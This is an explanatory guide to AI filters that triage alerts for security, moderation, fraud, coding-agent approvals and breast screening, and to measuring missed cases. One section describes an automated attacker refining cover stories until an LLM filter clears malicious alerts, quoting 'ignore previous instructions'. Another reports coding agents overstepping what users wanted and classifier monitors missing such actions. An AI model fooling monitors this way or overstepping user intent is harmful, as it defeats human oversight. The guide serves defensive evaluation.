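The AI made no mistakes on these emails. Based on larger samples, Microsoft estimates that the AI escalates about 80% of malicious emails and that about 80% of the emails it escalates are malicious. If 119 of 1,000 reported emails were malicious, the AI would also escalate 119 emails, but only 95 of those would be malicious. Most of the emails analysts saw would still be malicious, unlike in the example with 10,000 alerts. At the rates in the trial, analysts would catch about 83 malicious emails with the filter, compared with 94 if they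 read all 1,000. This difference could be due to chance, but the trial does not show that analysts catch as many malicious emails with the filter as without it.

Bono also labelled some malicious emails as harmless. Analysts who saw the wrong label missed 46% of them, while analysts without AI missed 17%. Bono concludes that showing analysts the emails that the AI labels harmless has little benefit. However, analysts without AI caught most of these malicious emails, so a team could have people check a sample of the emails labelled harmless, with the AI's label hidden.

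### Attackers learn what the filter clears

An attacker often writes part of the evidence, such as the name of a program or the reason given for a request. In Canale's simulation, an automated attacker changed this text, saw whether the model cleared the alert, and tried again. Crude instructions such as "ignore previous instructions" rarely worked. The attacker did much better with plausible cover stories, such as a claim that an engineering team had authorised a debugging tool for an urgent fix.

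With Flash-Lite, the attacker got 22% of the alerts cleared on the first attempt and 56% within eight attempts. The limits on what the model could clear reduced the eight-attempt figure to 30%. Gemini 4 was harder to fool, with 17% of alerts cleared within four attempts. Telling the model to treat all such text as untrusted did not solve the problem, because a cover story contains no instructions that the model could ignore.

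Filters can also miss new kinds of attack. Canale's complete system found about 60% of attacks in the original runs, but only 17% of attacks of types left out during tuning. A threshold that worked on last year's attacks may therefore fail on this year's. A team should test its filter on attack types absent from the training data, and always escalate the few kinds of alert that would be most harmful to miss.

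### Leave slack in the queue

The filter in the example escalates exactly as many alerts as the analysts can investigate, which is too many. In the simplest queueing model, where alerts arrive at random and the team works around the clock,

average time until a decision = 1 / (daily capacity − daily arrivals)

If reviewers can handle 600 alerts a day and 540 are escalated, each alert takes an average of 24 minutes, including waiting and review. At 590 alerts a day the average rises to 2.4 hours, and at 599 it is a whole day. At 600 the backlog keeps growing. Real alerts tend to come in bursts, which makes the delays longer.

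Lykouris and Weng built their model of content moderation around this problem. The AI makes three decisions:

- **Classify:** when a post arrives, the AI decides whether it stays up for now.
- **Admit:** the AI decides whether the post joins the queue for human review.
- **Schedule:** when a moderator becomes free, the AI decides which waiting post comes next.

The AI identifies only a post's type, and a human review reveals how harmful the post is. With the usual two thresholds, only borderline posts join the queue, because the AI is least certain about those. This method doesn't account for how serious a mistake would be. The following figures are invented.

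| | Crude jokes | Possible threats |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the post is harmful | 50% | 10% |
| Loss per hour if a harmful post stays up | 1 | 20 |
| Loss per hour if a harmless post comes down | 1 | 4 |
| Expected loss per hour if the AI keeps it | 0.5 | 2 |
| Expected loss per hour if the AI removes it | 0.5 | 3.6 |
| Loss that an immediate review avoids over 10 hours | 5 | 20 |

Without a review, the AI should choose whichever decision has the lower expected loss. A review avoids that remaining loss, so

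value of a review = hours the post will be seen × lower of the two expected losses per hour

Reviewing a possible threat is worth four times as much as reviewing the jokes, even though the AI rates the threat 90% likely to be harmless and its ratings of the jokes are completely uncertain.

Lykouris and Weng's algorithm then multiplies this value by a weight and compares the result with the number of posts of the same type already waiting. With a weight of 1, it would stop admitting jokes once five were waiting and possible threats once twenty were. Moderators next review the type with the most posts waiting, adjusted for how hard each type is to review.

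A fixed threshold cannot adapt in this way. In a busy hour, it sends moderators so many borderline posts that they reach some only after most viewers have seen them. In a quiet hour, moderators have time to spare while the AI makes avoidable mistakes on posts just outside the borderline range. In simulations, the new algorithm did substantially better than rules that ignore the queue. Security teams could use the same idea, since a possible ongoing data theft needs attention within minutes, while a report of outdated software can usually wait.

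The model does not include the effect on moderators. Prioritising posts with the most at stake could expose moderators to more distressing material, and automatically removing obvious violations leaves them with posts that are harder to judge. A platform that prioritises posts this way should also limit how much distressing material each moderator sees in a shift, even if some valuable reviews then have to wait or go to someone else.

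### Match fraud alerts to analysts

Fraud teams have to decide whether an alert needs review and which analyst should review it. Sending each alert to the best available analyst can waste that analyst's time.

| Chance of a wrong decision | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen card | 4% | 8% |
| Hijacked account | 5% | 30% |

If the stolen-card alert arrives first and goes to Ana, Ben gets the hijacked-account alert, and the team can expect 0.34 errors. If they swap alerts, the expected number falls to 0.13, even though Ana is better than Ben at both types.

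Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) automate the choice of whether the AI or a particular analyst decides each alert in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*. Their system estimates how likely the AI and each analyst are to be wrong on each alert. It then looks for the assignment with the lowest total cost of errors that keeps every analyst within a workload limit. The limits can change daily without retraining, and training requires only one analyst's decision for each past alert.

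In tests on fraud detection, the method reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% compared with other ways of assigning cases. However, the nine analysts were simulated, and most of the researchers work for Feedzai, a company that sells fraud detection software. Real analysts may tire, or judge differently once they receive mostly one kind of alert.

Alves and colleagues also disagree with Mozannar and colleagues' approach of training the AI and the rule for deferring together. An AI that has learned to leave certain cases to people will do badly on those cases when nobody is available. To cover nights, holidays and staff shortages, a fraud team therefore needs an AI that can give a reasonable answer on every alert, including those it would normally escalate.

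### Approval requests from AI agents

AI agents that write software often ask the user for permission before running a command, so the user ends up reviewing a queue in which nearly everything is harmless. Users of Claude Code, one such agent, approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Security analysts do much the same when they suppress whole types of alert.

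Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study but did not let them know what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic also ran the commands through an AI classifier. The table is calculated from the published counts.

| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
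| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the classifier caught 89.0%. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share caught to only 89.6%, because the testers caught few of the commands that the classifier missed.

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This looks like alert fatigue, although the testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the quickest to click. The testers had no code of their own at risk, so developers on real projects might be more careful. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product.

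In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier reviews the agent's requests in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports how an earlier version performed on 10,000 ordinary actions and on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. A fast check blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the overreaching ones. Adding a slower second check of the flagged actions reduced wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to.

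The classifier does not see the agent's explanations, so they can't affect whether it approves an action. This removes one source of cover stories like those in Canale's simulation. A security filter can't fully adopt this method, because text written by an attacker may be the only evidence of the attack.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users were not randomly assigned to the two modes, so differences between their tasks may explain part of the gap.

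OpenAI similarly uses a separate agent to judge approval requests from its coding agent, Codex. The reviewing agent approves about 99% of them, and sessions stop for a person about 200 times less often than with manual approval. Another option is to restrict what a coding agent can reach, so that routine actions need no approval. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes such restrictions, which reduced requests by 84% in internal use.

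Claude Code returns to manual approval after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents but only 3% of individual requests, which suggests that they pay more attention to larger decisions. Some of the rejected plans were probably harmless but not what the user wanted. Even so, asking users to approve a whole plan, and asking again before any irreversible step, is likely to get more careful review than asking about every command.

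## Measure accuracy when cleared cases are not followed up

Canale could count the attacks that the AI hid, because the attacks were part of a simulation. In live work, teams investigate the cases that reviewers flag and assume that the rest are negative. Missed positives are therefore counted as negatives, which makes accuracy look better than it is. This is called verification bias. Long follow-up through a disease registry removes most of it, but small audits of cleared cases do little to reduce it.

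In the illustrative screening programme, the AI escalates 68 of 70 cancers and clears the other 2. Suppose reviewers catch 58 of the 68. The measured sensitivity of the whole workflow then depends on which cancers are on record.

| Cancers the programme knows about | Known | Caught | Apparent sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those that reviewers caught | 58 | 58 | 100% |
| Also those that reviewers dismissed | 68 | 58 | 85% |
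| Also those that the AI cleared | 70 | 58 | 83% |

Specificity hardly changes, because 12 missed cancers are few compared with more than 9,900 healthy women. The specificity in a report can therefore be accurate even when the sensitivity is meaningless.

Published research has the same problem. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found verification bias in 54% of 112 diagnostic studies. Among the screening studies that Zeng and colleagues reviewed, two counted only cancers found at screening. In a Spanish study from the same review, a filter clearing scores of 1 to 7 would have missed 13 of the 113 cancers. All 13 were interval cancers, so without follow-up the filter would have appeared to miss none.

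### Why a small random audit proves little

Suppose radiologists re-read a random 700 of the 7,000 cleared examinations. On average, the sample will contain 0.2 cancers. Multiplying the number of cancers found by ten estimates the total among all cleared examinations.

| Cancers in the sample | Chance of this result | Estimated cancers among the 7,000 | Estimated sensitivity of the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
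| 0 | 81% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 18% | 10 | 87% |
| 2 | 1% | 20 | 77% |

The true values are 2 cancers and 97%. The audit's estimates match these values on average, but no single audit of this size can produce them.

Finding no cancers does set an upper limit. If m is the share of cleared examinations with cancer, the chance that n random ones include none is (1 − m)ⁿ. The 95% limit is the value of m that makes this chance 5%:

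(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − m) = −3.0. For small m, ln(1 − m) is almost exactly −m, so

m ≈ 3/n

This is the "rule of three". Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommend it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided n is above 30. For 700 examinations the limit is 0.43%, or 30 cancers among the 7,000. If the filter had cleared 30 cancers, its sensitivity would be only 69%.

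Radiologists would have to re-read about 8,580 cleared examinations without finding a cancer to show that the cancer rate among them is below the break-even yield of 1 in 2,860. The AI clears fewer examinations than that. Even if it cleared enough, the sample would probably include a cancer, since the true rate is 1 in 3,500.

These limits also hold only if re-reading finds every cancer. In the Norwegian data, double reading found only 21 of the 85 cancers with scores of 1 to 7, partly because some were not yet visible. If re-readers recognise a quarter of the cancers and find none in 700 examinations, the 7,000 could still contain up to 120 cancers.

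Re-reading the same percentage of cleared examinations is more informative in a larger programme. If the AI clears 70,000 examinations and radiologists re-read 7,000, they should find about 2 cancers. But the 95% confidence interval for the number of cancers among all 70,000 would still run from 2 to 72. An audit this size could reveal a serious failure, such as a software update that clears hundreds of obvious cancers, but it could not confirm that a good filter is still working well.

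### Audit more heavily near the threshold

Auditors can sample a larger share of the cleared cases that the AI almost escalated, where missed positives should be more common. To correct for the uneven sampling, they weight each positive they find by the number of cleared cases in its score range divided by the number audited in that range.

Suppose 1,500 of the cleared examinations have scores of 6 or 7 and 5,500 have lower scores. Radiologists re-read 500 of the first group and 200 of the second, so

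estimated cleared cancers = (1,500/500) × cancers found at scores 6 and 7 + (5,500/200) × cancers found at lower scores

A cancer found near the threshold counts as 3, and one found among the lower scores counts as 27.5. If radiologists find none, the rule of three still allows for up to 9 cancers near the threshold and about 80 among the lower scores. The audit gives a tight limit near the threshold, but only by making the limit for the lower scores much looser.

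That would be inefficient in breast screening. When positives are rare, the most efficient sampling rate is proportional to the square root of their frequency. The Norwegian yields were 1 in 2,550 for scores of 6 and 7 and 1 in 3,680 for lower scores, which would justify sampling only about 20% more heavily near the threshold.

Uneven sampling helps more where the AI ranks cases well and most of its misses fall just below the threshold. Even there, a team should audit some cases at every score, because an attacker with a convincing cover story may get an alert cleared with a score far below the threshold.

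### Correct for the missing checks

Begg and Greenes published the standard statistical correction in 1983. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains that it uses the proportion of disease among people who were checked to estimate how many of the others have it. The calculation is separate for each test result:

estimated positives = all cases with this result × (positives among checked cases / checked cases)

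*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an invented example of 500 people scanned for cancer.

| Scan result | People | Had a biopsy | Cancer confirmed | Estimated cancers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among only the people who had a biopsy, sensitivity is 50 of 55, or 91%. After correction, it falls to 67 of 117, or 57%, while specificity rises from 58% to 91%. The correction also lowered sensitivity from 97% to 86% in *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, a study of a needle test for breast cancer.

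The method assumes that, among people with the same test result, those who were checked are typical of those who were not. Statisticians call this "missing at random". If doctors had chosen the 40 people with normal scans because they could feel a lump, cancer would probably be less common among the other 360, and the estimate of 50 would be too high. According to *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, even the predictive values are wrong when such information influences who gets checked. The correction therefore works for a programme that audits a random sample of cleared women, but not for one that checks only those who report symptoms.

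A random audit can still give an unreliable estimate of sensitivity when it finds few missed cases. In the example, finding 1 cancer instead of 5 among the 40 normal scans would raise the corrected sensitivity from 57% to 87%, and finding none would raise it to 100%. Cronin and Vickers describe a cervical screening study that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, which one missed case would have reduced to 70%. A study of heart scans had 32 missed cases, and changing that number to 25 or 40 would have moved its sensitivity of 65% by only 3 points.

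In simulated screening studies of 5,000 people, of whom 10% were checked, the correction removed bias, so the average result was close to the truth. Individual results still varied so much that each study was only about as precise as one with 100 fully checked people, because the correction can't replace the missing information.

### Link cleared cases to a cancer registry

A cancer registry records diagnoses wherever they are made, so a programme can find missed cancers without re-reading any images. The procedure has four steps:

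1. Store the AI score, software version, threshold and final decision for every examination, including cleared ones.
2. Wait until the next scheduled screening is due, plus a few months for late appointments.
3. Match the women's identities with the registry and list everyone diagnosed after a negative result.
4. Sort these cancers into those the AI cleared and those that reviewers saw but dismissed.

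The last step matters because cancers the AI cleared may call for a lower threshold, while cancers that reviewers dismissed raise questions about how they judge escalated cases.

Some interval cancers cannot be seen on the screening mammogram, even in hindsight. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists who knew the diagnoses reviewed 46 interval cancers. They judged 8 to be clear misses, saw no sign of cancer in 19, and saw faint signs in the rest. The AI had given 19 of the 46 a score of 1 to 7, including 12 of those with no visible sign. A filter that cleared these scores would have cleared 19 cancers, of which a human reader could have caught at most about 7. A programme should report both the number of cancers cleared and the number a reader could have caught.

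The count also depends on how hard doctors look for cancer between screenings. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* describes 18 missed cancers in women with earlier breast surgery or biopsy markers. The women or their doctors felt 8 of them, and a chest scan done for another reason revealed 1. Doctors found the other 9 only because the women were at high risk and had extra MRI scans. A clinic that offers more MRI may therefore record more missed cancers even if it reads mammograms just as well.

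### How long to follow cases

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, an NHS study of Google's AI, followed 115,973 women for up to 39 months. British women are screened every three years, and the extra three months allowed for late appointments. The study counted cancers found at the original screening, between screenings (interval cancers), and at the next screening. The table shows how the AI's sensitivity changes depending on which of these cancers are included. The number flagged is calculated from the published percentages.

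| Cancers counted | Total | Flagged by the AI | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found at the original screening | 876 | about 800 | 91% |
| Plus interval cancers | 1,212 | about 884 | 73% |
| Plus cancers found at the next screening | 2,001 | about 1,082 | 54% |

All three figures describe the same software and images. The 91% leaves out cancers that the original readers missed, while the 54% includes some that may not have existed or been visible at the time. Neither is comparable with a figure based on a different follow-up period. The first human reader's sensitivity was only 44% under the definition with the longest follow-up, so comparing the AI with people under the same definition is safer than quoting either figure alone.

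Long follow-up also creates a selection problem. To confirm that women counted as healthy were healthy, the researchers replaced most women who had no later screening with similar women who did. They acknowledge that this may have excluded women whose circumstances made regular attendance difficult. Local databases were also missing some interval cancers, so they added known cases until each service's rate matched the rate in national records.

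Three months of follow-up in the live part of the study was enough to confirm the 73 cancers found at screening, but not to find those that both people and the AI had missed. A programme can publish such early results if it labels them as provisional. For a two-year screening interval, a final count needs at least 24 months of follow-up, and preferably a few more to include late appointments.

### Flags that nobody investigated

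Studies of old images can also overcount the AI's false alarms. If both radiologists judged a woman's images normal, she was not recalled, so nobody knows whether she had cancer at the time. If the AI then flags her images, a study without follow-up counts the flag as a false alarm even if she did have cancer.

In the NHS study, the AI flagged about 84 interval cancers and 198 cancers found at the next screening. If only cancers found at the original screening counted, all 282 of these flags would be counted as false alarms. Specificity would barely change, but the share of flagged women counted as having cancer would fall from about 14% to 11%.

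Some of those 282 flags were probably due to chance, because the AI also flagged 5.7% of healthy women, and at that rate it would flag about 45 of the 789 cancers found at the next screening. When it flagged one of these cancers, it marked the correct breast in 86% of cases but the precise lesion in only 53%. A study should therefore check the location of the mark before counting a flag as an early detection.

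Researchers can learn whether a cleared case was really cancer-free by waiting for later results or by checking further straight away. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a Norwegian study, classified women with high scores as cancer-free only after two more negative screenings, which took up to six years. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study that Lehnen and colleagues describe, examinations with high AI scores went to the consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged them, though the meeting could still dismiss a real cancer. Salim, Liu and colleagues (2024) went further in *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, a randomised trial that used AI to choose women for an MRI scan.

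### Compare whole workflows

A programme that only wants to know whether a filter is better than its present method doesn't need to find every missed cancer. In a paired design, such as the Spanish AITIC trial, both methods assess every case and a flag from either leads to further tests. According to *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*, the AI strategy found 228 cancers and standard reading found 198. If T is the unknown total,

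relative sensitivity = (228/T) / (198/T) = 1.15

The total number of cancers, T, cancels out, so the comparison is valid even though both strategies missed some cancers. Absolute sensitivity still depends on T. The two strategies together found 252 cancers, of which the AI strategy found 90%. If both missed another 60, the AI strategy's sensitivity would be 73%.

The paired design also shows at which step the AI strategy missed cancers. Standard reading found 24 cancers that the AI strategy missed. The AI had cleared 11 of them, and radiologists in the AI strategy read the other 13 but did not recall the women. However, a paired trial cannot compare interval cancers between the two strategies.

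Randomising women between whole workflows makes that comparison possible. In the Swedish MASAI trial, Gommers and colleagues compared interval cancers per 1,000 women, a measure that doesn't require estimating how many cancers each group had at the start. If some diagnoses are missing from the registry, the missing share should be about the same in both groups.

A trial may need to be very large. If a filter raised the number of interval cancers from 10 to 12 per 10,000 women, a trial would need about 430,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The trial would also measure only the combined effect of clearing cases and changing how people read the rest.

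Running the AI afterwards on the control group can help separate the two. Radiologists read those examinations without a filter, so the AI's scores show which of the cancers they found were in cases it would have cleared. In Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*, Kristina Lång says her team is doing this with MASAI's control group to test whether AI support reduces false positives in low-risk examinations and missed cancers in high-risk ones.

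In the German PRAIM study, Eisemann and colleagues already have AI scores for both groups. The AI rated 3,140 control-group examinations suspicious enough to trigger a warning if a radiologist judged them normal, but radiologists in this group saw no warnings. Follow-up will show how many of the women whose flagged examinations were judged normal later had cancer, and therefore how useful the warnings would have been. This method still needs a registry, because control-group radiologists also miss cancers, and it cannot show how they would have read a filtered list.

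### When there is no registry

If a bank's filter clears a fraudulent payment, the bank may not learn of the fraud until the customer disputes the payment weeks later. A company may discover an intrusion after months, or never. These late reports are also a biased sample, because people notice large losses more often than small ones. The Begg and Greenes correction would therefore be unreliable if a team treated these reports as a random audit.

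Late reports remain useful if the team compares cases of the same age. Payments cleared last week will look safer than those cleared last year because customers have had less time to report fraud. If past records show that 60% of reports arrive within 30 days, dividing the 30-day count by 0.6 estimates the total number that will eventually arrive. This estimate excludes fraud that is never reported.

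Blocked payments create the same problem as flags that nobody investigated. Once the bank stops a payment, it may never learn whether the payment was legitimate. The bank could let through a small random sample of low-value payments that it would otherwise block and watch for disputes. This has a known cost in fraud, so managers should set a limit on that cost beforehand.

Seeded test cases are another way to measure sensitivity. A security team can stage known attacks and run the resulting alerts through the filter along with all the others. If the team stages 60 attacks and the filter escalates them all, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 5% for its miss rate on attacks of that kind. A random audit of similar size could not show this, because it would contain almost no attacks.

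The team can then estimate how many real attacks the filter clears:

cleared attacks = escalated attacks × (1 − sensitivity) / sensitivity

In the earlier security example, the filter escalates 18 real attacks a day. If its sensitivity is 90%, as estimated from seeded cases, it clears about 2 real attacks a day. But if real attacks are harder to recognise than the seeded ones and the true sensitivity is 60%, it clears 12. The estimate also requires knowing how many escalated alerts were real attacks, and analysts miss some of those.

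Seeded cases can only represent attacks that someone thought to stage. Canale's system found a much smaller share of attacks from types left out during tuning, so a high score on familiar examples is weak evidence about new ones. A team should replace its seeded cases regularly and keep them out of the AI's training data. It should also continue random audits, which can turn up kinds of attack nobody had imagined.

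### What every team should report

Anyone judging a filter needs the counts behind its percentages. The table gives a minimum report for the illustrative programme, assuming two years of complete follow-up and the earlier estimate of 158 false recalls.

| What to report | Illustrative programme |
|---|---|
| Software version, threshold and dates of any changes | One version and threshold all year |
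| Cases received, cleared, escalated and not scored | 10,000, 7,000, 3,000 and 0 |
| Positives caught and false alarms | 58 and 158 |
| Positives discovered later, by route | 10 dismissed by reviewers, 2 cleared by the AI |
| Sensitivity of the filter, the reviewers and both together | 68/70 (97%), 58/68 (85%) and 58/70 (83%) |
| Length and completeness of follow-up | 24 months, all 10,000 women |
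| Cleared cases audited, how they were chosen and checked, and the result | 700 chosen at random and re-read by a radiologist, no cancers, upper limit 30 among the 7,000 if re-readers miss none |
| Seeded cases, by type, and how many the filter escalated | None used |

Until follow-up is complete, the entries for later discoveries and sensitivity should read "not yet known". A team without a registry may never be able to fill them in. In that case, it should publish its audit limit and seeded results instead of a sensitivity based only on the cases it caught.
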